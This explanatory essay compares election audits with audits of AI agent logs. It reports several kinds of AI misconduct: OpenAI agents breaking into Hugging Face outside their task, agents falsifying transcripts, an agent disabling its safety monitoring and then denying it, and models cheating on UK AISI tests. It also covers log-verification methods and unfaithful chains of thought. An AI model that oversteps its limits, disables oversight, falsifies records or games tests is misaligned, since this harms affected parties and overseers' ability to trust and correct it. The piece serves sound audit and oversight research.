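METR's final report relies on two sources from OpenAI. One is a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

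### Checking the transcripts against the message board

The investigators could not tell from the transcripts alone whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant ones. The message board was a partly separate record that kept each agent's messages whether or not the investigators had that agent's transcript. They could therefore pick messages at random and look for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

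They first did this with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR identified the writer of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched more carefully and identified six. When it repeated this with about 300 messages, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board. Some were also in the earlier set. The investigators sampled 100 messages from the board. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and matched six more to an agent without finding the action. They could not identify the author of the remaining message.

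METR concluded from this that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. It estimated that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of the activity, because some ended too early and system resets had erased parts of others. A sample of 100 messages supports the first estimate reasonably well. If 5 percent of messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the chance of finding no more than one such message in the sample would be below 4 percent.

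Carteret officials had made the same kind of comparison with their list of early voters. Here it changed the investigation by revealing that the first dataset omitted most of the attack, even though OpenAI had supplied both records. However, a sample of messages can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and the search that produced the larger set also looked for the board. METR found some communication elsewhere and judged it to be a small share of the total.

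### What the transcripts could not settle

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators therefore estimated these times by finding moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and spacing the actions in between evenly. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR found the estimates accurate in most cases but could not always be sure which agent had made a discovery first.

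The investigators also could not query the main model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The company said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore put the model in the same situation again to see what it would do, whereas in Sarasota GAO could cast new ballots on the machines that had recorded the disputed ones.

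Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious cases but could not rule out others that it had missed. Dai and colleagues studied a narrower problem. Their ledger guards against a dishonest harness, and most of their tests used a closed environment where the agent was not trying to interfere with the record. A recorder also has to be secure against agents that may be skilled at breaking into computers.

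There was so much text that the three investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It once missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

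The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. Another reason for caution is that all three AI readers in experiments by Dai and colleagues overstated how well their evidence was supported.

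### Agents' accounts of their own actions

An agent's own account of what it did is not evidence that it behaved well, although asking for one would be much easier than checking records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI could tell the denial was false only because it had another source of information.

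An agent's admission of wrongdoing is stronger evidence than a denial. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task, and METR relied on such passages to explain why they had joined in. The agents seemed to assume that the automatic scorer would not read their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to impress the scorer. But the investigators were unsure why the agents assumed this, and a future model might not make the same assumption. Because the reasoning is still text from the system under investigation, it can support an explanation of the agents' motives, but the claim that they broke into Hugging Face needs evidence from Hugging Face.

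### What Hugging Face's records added

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on July 16, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used this log, which OpenAI did not control, to reconstruct the sequence of the attack, list the passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

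Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion but did not know which model the system used. Zhao's auditor has the same problem with the fourth email, and can see from the gateway that someone sent it but not who. OpenAI had the missing information in transcripts of the agents' actions but had not recognized what the agents were doing.

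Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert followed on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. It said so publicly on July 21. Citing a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, at the moment of discovery, the company asked to have the credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

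Like paper ballots, transcripts help only if somebody checks them. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way, despite a nearly complete set of transcripts. According to Forlini, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The two companies' records also support each other. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruder on July 13, and METR found that on the same day, agents in OpenAI's transcripts discovered that their access no longer worked. Matching every event in Hugging Face's log against the actions in the transcripts would be a stronger test, much like the comparison Dai and colleagues' program makes. It would show whether the transcripts omitted any action that reached Hugging Face, but it would not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems, where no outsider was recording.

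Hugging Face's log is independent of OpenAI, but Hugging Face has its own interest in how serious the damage appears. The company said outside forensic specialists were helping with its investigation.

Hugging Face also had trouble finding an AI model to help read the log. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, and used it on its own computers. METR's team had run into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without them. An outside auditor who depends on a developer's model to read the evidence needs the developer to provide both the records and a model that will process them.

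### How independent was the investigation?

The review is open to criticism because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI requested it and limited the dates it covered. METR says the period ran from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also ruled out any judgment of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal investigation.

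OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

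METR describes its access much more favourably and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a busy period and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had identified. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

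The report gives some reason to believe this, since it contains a great deal that is embarrassing to OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses in enough detail for readers to judge them. The analysis was independent in the sense that OpenAI did not write it, but nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI's systems and reached the investigators through OpenAI's staff.

METR's access to the data depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. On August 3 METR proposed a broader dataset that would have given more assurance of completeness, but offered to go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take too long to assemble. About a week later it changed its mind and supplied most of what the investigators wanted. Otherwise, the published account of the attack would have been based on roughly 30 percent of the activity, and METR could have said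 so but could not have demanded the rest.

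## Recounting ballots and re-running models

METR's investigators could read the agents' transcripts but could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it. Election officials who have kept their paper ballots can always repeat the count. The most thorough recount is a full count by hand, which takes a lot of work. After most elections, a much smaller check is enough.

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The *risk limit* is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. As Appel and Stark explain, an audit with a risk limit of 5 percent has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome and no chance of overturning a correct one. "Outcome"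 here means who won, so a scanner that misread a few hundred ballots in a lopsided race would pass the audit.

### Polling the ballots

*Ballot polling* works like an exit poll but, as Appel and Stark point out, avoids the errors that arise when voters decline to answer or answer falsely. In a two-candidate race, let s be the reported winner's share of the votes and α the risk limit. The standard test has four steps.

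1. Officials publish the reported result and only then choose the random numbers that will select the sample. Colorado does this by rolling dice in public.
2. They set a running score, W, to 1.
3. They draw a ballot at random and read it. A vote for the reported winner multiplies W by 2s, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). A blank leaves W unchanged.
4. If W has reached 1/α, they confirm the result. Otherwise they draw another ballot, or give up on sampling and count everything.

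The order of the first step matters because software that knew which ballots officials would check could cheat on the others.

Suppose the machines report a win by 51 percent to 49, and the risk limit is 5 percent. W starts at 1, each ballot for the winner multiplies it by 1.02, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.98. The audit confirms the result if W reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, W is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 percent at each draw, like a dollar staked on a series of fair bets. The chance of turning one dollar into 20 by fair bets is at most one in 20, because a better chance would give the bettor a profit on average. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair, so the chance is no higher. The audit therefore confirms a wrong result at most 5 percent of the time.

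When the reported shares are correct, W tends to grow, and the average number of ballots needed is about

n ≈ ln(1/α) / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))]

For s = 0.51 and α = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.000200, or about 15,000 ballots. Any one audit may need far fewer or far more.

### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

A *comparison audit* needs fewer ballots because it uses more information. The voting system must produce a record of how it read each ballot, and officials must be able to find the matching sheet of paper. They draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

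Let m be the reported margin as a share of all the ballots. The most that an error on one ballot can add to the winner's lead is two votes, which happens when the machine reads a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the reported outcome is wrong, then, at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots must contain errors in the winner's favour. With a 2-point margin, that is one ballot in 100. The formula that GAO's firmware sample illustrated gives the chance that n draws miss them all:

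(1 − m/2)^n

This falls below 5 percent at 299 ballots.

Officials also need a rule for what to do when they find an error. A standard rule computes a factor for each ballot and multiplies the factors together:

(1 − m/2γ) / (1 − e/2γ)

Here e is the number of votes by which the machine overstated the winner's lead on that ballot, and γ is a constant slightly above 1, commonly 1.039. The audit ends when the product falls to α. If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote error would make the product infinite and force a full hand count. The allowance for errors raises the minimum sample for a 2-point margin from 299 ballots to 310. Officials would need 378 ballots if the sample included one blank ballot that the machine had counted for the winner, and about 650 if it instead included one of the loser's ballots counted for the winner.

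Appel and Stark give a rougher rule of 7 divided by the margin, which comes to 350 ballots for the same race. The advantage of comparison audits over polling audits grows as the race gets closer, because halving the margin doubles the comparison sample but quadruples the polling sample.

| Margin | Polling, average sample | Comparison, if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 61 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |
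| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |

Appel and Stark say that finding a ballot and writing down two or three of its votes takes about two minutes. At that rate, the comparison audit of the 2-point race would take about ten hours and the polling audit about 500 hours. Neither figure depends on turnout, provided the sample is a small part of the total. For California's 2018 primary for governor, with about seven million ballots and a margin of 8.76 percent for the last spot on the general election ballot, Appel and Stark calculate that a comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots and a polling audit 443.

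The arithmetic assumes that the paper is complete and genuine. Officials therefore need what Appel and Stark call a compliance audit, in which they check the seals on ballot boxes, the records of who handled them, and the number of ballots against the number of people who signed in to vote. They also need a list of the boxes and the number of ballots in each, made without relying on the voting system. Otherwise, a box that the scanners missed could be missing from the list too, and no sample would include it.

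### Georgia's hand count in 2020

Joe Biden led Donald Trump in Georgia by about a quarter of a percentage point in the 2020 presidential election. Because the margin was so narrow, a polling audit with a 5 percent risk limit would have needed more than 900,000 ballots on average. Georgia instead had its counties count all of the roughly five million ballots by hand.

The hand count put Biden ahead by 12,284 votes, 386 fewer than his lead of 12,670 in the machine totals that the state certified afterwards. The hand count also uncovered more than 5,000 ballots that were missing from the first totals. Floyd County had failed to scan some of its ballots, and Fayette County had not uploaded the votes from a memory card. These votes reduced Biden's lead but did not change the winner. People who count by hand make mistakes too, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show which was more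 accurate.

Georgia had replaced its paperless DREs only the year before. In remarks quoted in *Georgia's Ballot-Marking Devices* (2021), Appel argued that if the state had still been using them, nobody could have disproved the allegations that someone had hacked the election. He also thought that the audit would have caught hacked scanners. But most Georgians who voted in person had used ballot-marking devices, and the audit could not show that the devices had printed what those voters chose.

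### What re-execution requires

The nearest equivalent to a recount for an AI output is *re-execution*, which means running the model again on a logged input to check whether it could have produced the logged output. For example, an investigator who doubted the wording of the agent's email to the supplier could give the same model the same input and see whether it wrote the same message.

The operator must have kept several things for this to work:

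- **The weights**, the numbers that the model learned in training, in the exact version and numerical format in use at the time.
- **The settings**, such as the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words.
- **The random seed**, a number from which the software generates all its other random numbers, so that the same seed produces the same sequence.
- **The full input**, including any hidden instructions from the developer and the earlier steps of the task.
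- **The tool results** that the model received at each step.

An investigator re-running a model has to reuse the logged tool results, because calling the tools again could send a second email or return a web page that has since changed. The software version and chip type also matter because they affect the arithmetic.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Most software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. At a temperature of zero, the software adds nothing and picks the token with the highest score. A model should therefore give the same answer to the same prompt every time if the temperature is zero or the random numbers come from the same seed.

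Re-running a model on real hardware often does not reproduce the original output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of additions inside a model depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Rounding usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens have almost the same score. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

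*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran the same input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different outputs. An auditor who expected an exact match would therefore accuse many honest operators.

Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the system add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests. Every run then gives identical results as long as the model, software and chip stay the same, so an auditor only has to check that the results match. But companies use several types of chip and change their software often. Reproducible arithmetic can also be slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the library of reproducible operations in one system, Verde, slows a model on a single chip by 58 to 98 percent.

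### Checks that tolerate rounding

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that works without identical arithmetic. The checker feeds the logged text through the model, rather than having it write a new answer, and finds which token the model would have chosen at each position given everything before it. One rounding difference therefore can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Checking is also faster than writing the original answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

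Let z_i be token i's score plus the random number that the seed assigns to it. The checker's measure of disagreement at each position is

d = (largest z_i) − (z of the logged token)

The value of d is zero if the checker would have chosen the logged token, small if rounding decided a near-tie, and large if the model would hardly ever have chosen that token. The checker averages d over many tokens and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold based on runs known to be honest. The operator's only extra work is using a seed that the checker knows.

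The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (weights). They collected about a million tokens in each of nine configurations, some honest but with different chips or software, and others with a deliberate fault. Honest runs matched the checker's choice on more than 98 percent of tokens. The check could almost perfectly distinguish the honest model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to cut costs, within 300 tokens of output. Smaller changes to the numerical format took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. These results allow for false alarms on 1 percent of honest batches. When the provider and the checker used different chips, the method could not reliably detect the smallest changes in the 30-billion-parameter model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

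The method needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually writes the same thing. With the smaller changes, more than 95 percent of tokens often still matched. The method is therefore well suited to showing that a company served the wrong model all month, but not that one short email came from the wrong model. An edited log should be easier to detect, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test edited text. If the harness had changed "20 November" to "27 November" after the model wrote it, the altered token would probably have a large d, unless the model had given the two dates nearly equal probability.

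These faults occur in practice, often by accident. Some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on rough measures of how it called tools. For weeks, a bug at Anthropic kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

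A checker can learn more from each token if the operator also saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full set of values, and adds 0.26 milliseconds of work per token on a 13-billion-parameter model.

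In their tests, the method made no errors. It detected every change of model and every altered prompt, including one with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, and it accepted every honest run across different chips and software. An earlier method, SVIP, had wrongly rejected more than 4 percent of honest outputs and accepted about 3 percent of false ones. But Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after studying the same error statistics, so the method may make errors on new data. They also found only a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or the weights to be harder to detect.

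Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint that detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier methods. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of contributors' computers, which the organizers did not control. The organizers used TOPLOC to check the contributors' work, which they could do up to 100 times faster than the contributors produced it, and they penalized anyone who failed. Contributors did not know which outputs would be checked, so the organizers could save further effort by checking only a sample.

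A matching fingerprint does not prove that the model chose the words in a log, which is a serious weakness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could write any text, run the correct model over it, and save the resulting fingerprint, which would match the text. A harness that altered an email could pass the check in the same way, by making a new fingerprint. Comparing the tokens with the seed closes this gap, because the seed leaves the model very few words to choose from.

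Users can check some open models today by requesting answers at zero temperature, which need no seed. But a dishonest company could run the proper model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Parallel testing of voting machines had the same problem with software that could recognize a test.

### When outsiders cannot have the weights

All these checks require the weights, and most leading AI companies keep theirs secret, so a customer can't re-run the model, although a regulator with access to the weights could. The check can instead be run in protected hardware that reveals which program it is running but keeps the data private. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs a full-precision copy of the model in such hardware and measures how far the company's faster version departs from it. The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker. Song reports that running a model on a protected H100,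 a widely used AI chip, reduced its output by 2.9 percent when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for that trust. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. It then converts the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a file showing that the committed weights satisfy them for a given input and output. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights, and a company that had used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a valid one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, and suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that covers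 an entire reply but does not fully hide the weights. Both are much faster than zkLLM, the leading system of 2024. The table gives the times for a single graphics chip.

| System | Parameters | What the run proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion active per token | One output token for each of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
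| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens, including a 16-token reply | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | Random parts of the calculation behind one reply | 450 seconds | Yes |

According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token for a single prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times relative to running the model. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. At these rates, a company could prove a disputed answer or a small random sample, but could hardly prove every step of every agent.

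FlashProve and Sable also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. They replace the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, which makes the calculation exact. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. A company would have to serve customers the whole-number version for the proof to apply to what they received.

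Song's system, FlashProve-Next, works with the ordinary arithmetic. It proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation and allows for rounding within each. At its default settings, it tolerates violations in just under half of the generated tokens. That is strict enough to catch a company that sends requests to a cheaper model, but it could miss a change to a single word, which may be what matters in a disputed email. Song calculates that lowering the tolerance to 10 percent would require 6.6 times as many samples.

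### How many outputs to check

Suppose that one output in 1,000 did not come from the stated model, and that an auditor checks outputs at random with a perfectly reliable test. The chance of finding at least one false output in n checks is 1 − 0.999^n. For this to reach 99 percent,

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600

As in an election audit, the number is about the same whether the log contains a million outputs or a billion.

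Real checks are less reliable. If each one had an even chance of recognizing a false output, the auditor would need about 9,200. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 4,600 checks would produce about 46 false alarms, but only four or five of the outputs checked would be false. Even if the checks caught all of them, only about one alarm in 11 would be genuine. The auditor would need a slower, more exact check, such as a zero-knowledge proof, for the flagged outputs.

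Sampling is also better suited to checking an overall result than to finding a rare error. A risk-limiting audit can ignore errors too few to change the winner, but a single unauthorized payment by an AI system could matter a great deal, even if all its other outputs were harmless. To have a 99 percent chance of finding one false output among a million, an auditor would have to check 990,000 of them.

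A smaller sample may still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves a few randomly chosen layers of a model's calculation. Let g be what an operator gains by cheating once, a the chance of an audit, p the chance that the audit detects the cheating, and F the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

a × p × F > g

When an operator falsifies only one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, p is 3/161. The penalty would then need to be about 54 times the gain if the auditor checked every output, and 537 times if it checked one in ten. The method works only if the operator commits to the whole calculation before learning which layers the auditor will choose, just as election officials publish their totals before rolling the dice.

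### What a match proves

If the logged output passes a reliable check, the auditor knows that this model, with these settings, could have produced this output from this input. If the seed is known, so few other outputs are possible that the auditor can be close to saying the model would have produced this one. Without the seed, the evidence may be very weak. For example, many models would answer "yes" to the same question, so a logged "yes" does little to identify which model wrote it.

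A match doesn't show when the calculation took place. Song notes that a proof establishes only that the company has a valid calculation for the answer, and the company could have done that calculation afterwards. This may not matter to a customer who only wants to know that the answer came from the right model, but an investigator who needs to know when an agent acted would need another source for the time.

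A match also does not show that the input was genuine. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues where the harness reported a failing test to the model as passed, the log contained the same false result. Re-running the model would have reproduced its reply to that result and detected no problem. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that tool results are true.

Re-running the model can't reveal a reply that the harness left out of the log, and even a logged reply can be incomplete. Solberg points out that if someone cuts off the end of an answer, FlashProve accepts the rest as a valid shorter answer. An auditor therefore needs a separate count of the model's replies, such as the provider's record of calls, just as election officials need a list of ballot boxes compiled without the scanners.

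Finally, a match doesn't show that the action was right or even took place. If an agent lied to its user, re-running the model would reproduce the lie. Re-running the model that attacked Hugging Face might have confirmed that it wrote the commands in the transcripts, but not what those commands did.

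## Where an AI log differs from a ballot

When officials recount ballots by hand, the new total replaces the old one and usually ends the dispute. Re-running a model can't end a dispute about what an agent did, because it shows only what the model could have written. Some of the other differences between AI logs and ballots weaken the case for independent AI records, and others strengthen it.

### What a recount can settle

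A marked ballot is the voter's decision in the form the law counts. Castro notes that when a machine keeps both paper and electronic records, election law determines which is the true ballot. A legislature can therefore decide before an election how officials will resolve a mismatch between the two.

No law can make one record of an event the correct one. Suppose the agent's log records that it told the supplier to expect delivery on 20 November, but the message in the supplier's inbox gives the date as 27 November. A court could hold the firm to the date the supplier received, but its ruling wouldn't change what the agent sent. The harness may have logged the wrong date, or the supplier may have edited its copy. An investigator would need a third source, such as the mail server's copy, which would be better evidence but still not proof.

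NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, written by a group advising on federal voting standards, ranks three tasks from easiest to hardest: noticing that two totals differ, finding the cause, and working out the right answer. If paper ballots are trustworthy, officials can skip the second task, since they can recount without knowing why the scanner failed. An investigator with two conflicting records of an email usually has to find the cause, because neither record has authority over the other.

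Correcting an error also achieves less with an AI agent than in an election. Once officials know who won, the right candidate can take office, but if an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file, a perfect record of the deletion doesn't bring the file back. These differences weaken the case for independent AI records, which can make disputes easier to resolve but can't settle them with the finality of a recount.

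### When nobody is watching

Only the voter knows what a ballot should contain, so after voters leave, no audit can detect a vote that the machine recorded wrongly but consistently. For this reason, the NIST working group gave up its hope of treating misrecorded votes as an ordinary audit risk that officials could reduce by checking more carefully. A paper trail helps because voters can check the record before they leave.

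Agents rarely have a witness who can check the record as a voter checks a paper ballot. An owner who tells an agent in the evening to rearrange next week's deliveries knows the goal but not the forty steps it will take, and may be asleep when the agent takes them. Having the owner approve important steps would restore only part of the voter's check. The working group distinguishes direct verification, in which voters inspect the ballot with their own senses, from indirect verification, in which a device displays it for them. An approval window is indirect, so a faulty harness could show the owner one recipient and send the email to another.

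An AI agent's action often leaves something that a person can check later. An email it sends to a supplier, for example, will still be in the supplier's inbox, whereas a paperless DRE voting machine can switch a vote without leaving any trace outside the machine. Many voters don't check their printouts anyway, so losing that check matters less than it first appears.

The problem is worst for actions that change nothing. If the agent opened a confidential salary file while looking for the delivery schedule, nobody could discover this the next day unless the access was recorded at the time. The case for automatic recording is therefore stronger when no person is watching. Prime III's video recorder provided such a record for a voting machine.

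### Ballot secrecy and the bank ledger

Verifying a vote is easy if the vote doesn't have to be secret. Castro gives the example of a show of hands, which lets everyone in the room check the count but also shows them how the others voted.

Defenders of DREs often overlooked how much secrecy changes the problem. Castro called the machines "similar to ATMs" and pointed out that Americans trusted computers with online banking. Larry Ensminger, an executive at the voting-machine maker Global Election Systems, told the trade site ATM Marketplace that many existing bank machines were well suited to voting and that the technology could be ready in two or three years. According to the same article, more than one supporter asked why technology secure enough for banking should not be trustworthy enough for elections.

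Techdirt's *E-Voting Is Very Different From E-Banking* argued that the main defence against ATM fraud is the long trail of records, not the machine. Suppose an ATM gives a customer $200 but takes $2,000 from the account. The customer has a receipt, and the next statement shows the wrong amount. The machine holds $1,800 more cash than it should, and a camera may have filmed the withdrawal. CircleID's *Once again why internet voting doesn't work* (2020) adds that a bank has a complete list of where its money came from and went, and can reverse most transactions. When it can't, it can at least tell the customer which account received the money.

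The statement and the refund both require the bank to link a transaction to a customer, but elections forbid linking a vote to a voter. VotingWorks' *The Secret Ballot* explains that even the people who run the voting system must be unable to find out how anyone voted, whereas nobody expects an account to be secret from the bank. Voters should also be able to lie about their choice and be believed. A receipt that showed the vote would let a vote buyer or an employer demand proof, so *Of Paper Trails and Voter Receipts* (2008) warns against giving voters receipts like those from department stores. Castro points out that VVPAT printers also put secrecy at risk when they store votes in order on a continuous reel.

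Scientific American's *E-Voting* compares the voter's position to having a bank account without statements or receipts. Officials can still compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in, which is how Carteret County discovered its loss. They can also look for voters who don't exist or never came. In the 1948 Texas race, lawyers for Lyndon Johnson's opponent tracked down people whose names had been added to the list, and those people testified that they had not voted. But neither check would reveal a switched vote.

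An agent's actions are usually much more like bank transactions than votes. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $4,800 for a $480 invoice. The table compares the evidence of that mistake with the evidence of an error at an ATM and on a paperless DRE.

| | ATM withdrawal | Vote on a paperless DRE | Agent's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record for the person affected | Receipt and statement | None that shows the vote | The bank's statement |
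| Record outside the machine | Cash count, camera | List of who voted, but not how | The bank's ledger, the supplier's invoice |
| Who could notice a wrong entry later | The customer or the bank | Nobody | The owner, the bank or the supplier |
| Usual remedy | Refund | None, or a new election | Refund |

An auditor can match the agent's log with the bank's ledger by account, time and amount. This is easier if both contain the same transaction number.

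Independent AI records can be linked, which makes them more useful than any records an election could permit but also reduces privacy. Linking also weakens the case for requiring new records everywhere. If a bank already keeps its own record of every payment, a second copy from the AI developer adds little.

Much of what agents do involves no outside party, such as a bank or supplier, that would keep its own record. When an agent rewrites a program on its developer's own servers, the harness's log may be the only record of what happened. A rule requiring independent records would add the most in such cases.

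### No total to check

In an election, voters answer a fixed question and their votes are added into a total. Auditors of an AI log have no agreed unit for measuring whether an agent behaved properly. If one command deletes ten thousand files, a reader of the log might count that as one act or as ten thousand. Auditors also have no margin of victory against which to judge how many errors would matter.

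If a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the only test that fails, a complete log would record the deletion. But one reviewer might call it cheating, while another might think the test was out of date. NIST recognizes a similar problem with ambiguous ballots, because nobody can measure a system's accuracy without knowing the right result. Election officials can write rules for stray pen marks, but it is much harder to write rules for an instruction such as "tidy up this folder".

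Researchers who try to count misbehaviour face the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In its own account of cheating during its tests, UK AISI says it counted attempts with an automated monitor. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. They treat the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

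Suppose such a monitor had caught 80 percent of the known examples and then found 40 real attempts in a new set of logs. The obvious estimate of the total would be

40 / 0.8 = 50

The known examples are ones that people already recognized as cheating, and the monitor may be worse at finding subtler kinds. Even reading every log by hand would not settle the number if the readers disagreed about what counts as cheating.

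This weakens the case for any rule meant to produce an overall verdict on an agent's conduct, but it matters less for narrower questions. An auditor can count the emails that left a firm in March without approval, as in Zhao's example. UK AISI learned of one attempt at cheating through a security alert in its own systems, and checking whether an alert went off doesn't require a theory of good conduct.

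### Why the agent did it

Election auditors don't need to know why people voted as they did. In an AI investigation, the reason for an agent's action can determine what should happen next. If an agent deletes a company's backups, it may have confused two folders, or it may have been removing evidence of an earlier mistake, and the commands in the log could be identical. In the first case the company might only need to restrict the agent's access to backups, but in the second it would have good reason to stop using the model.

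A model's chain of thought may omit whatever influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often this happens in twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, and Young checked whether the chain of thought in those runs acknowledged the hint.

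The share of cases in which a model's chain of thought acknowledged what had influenced its answer ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The exact figures depend on how researchers judge an acknowledgment, and three methods that Young applied to the same cases gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from an agent's usual work. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a factor's absence from the chain of thought as evidence that it had no influence.

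Young counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' chains of thought but in only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A log that kept only the answers would have lost most of the acknowledgments.

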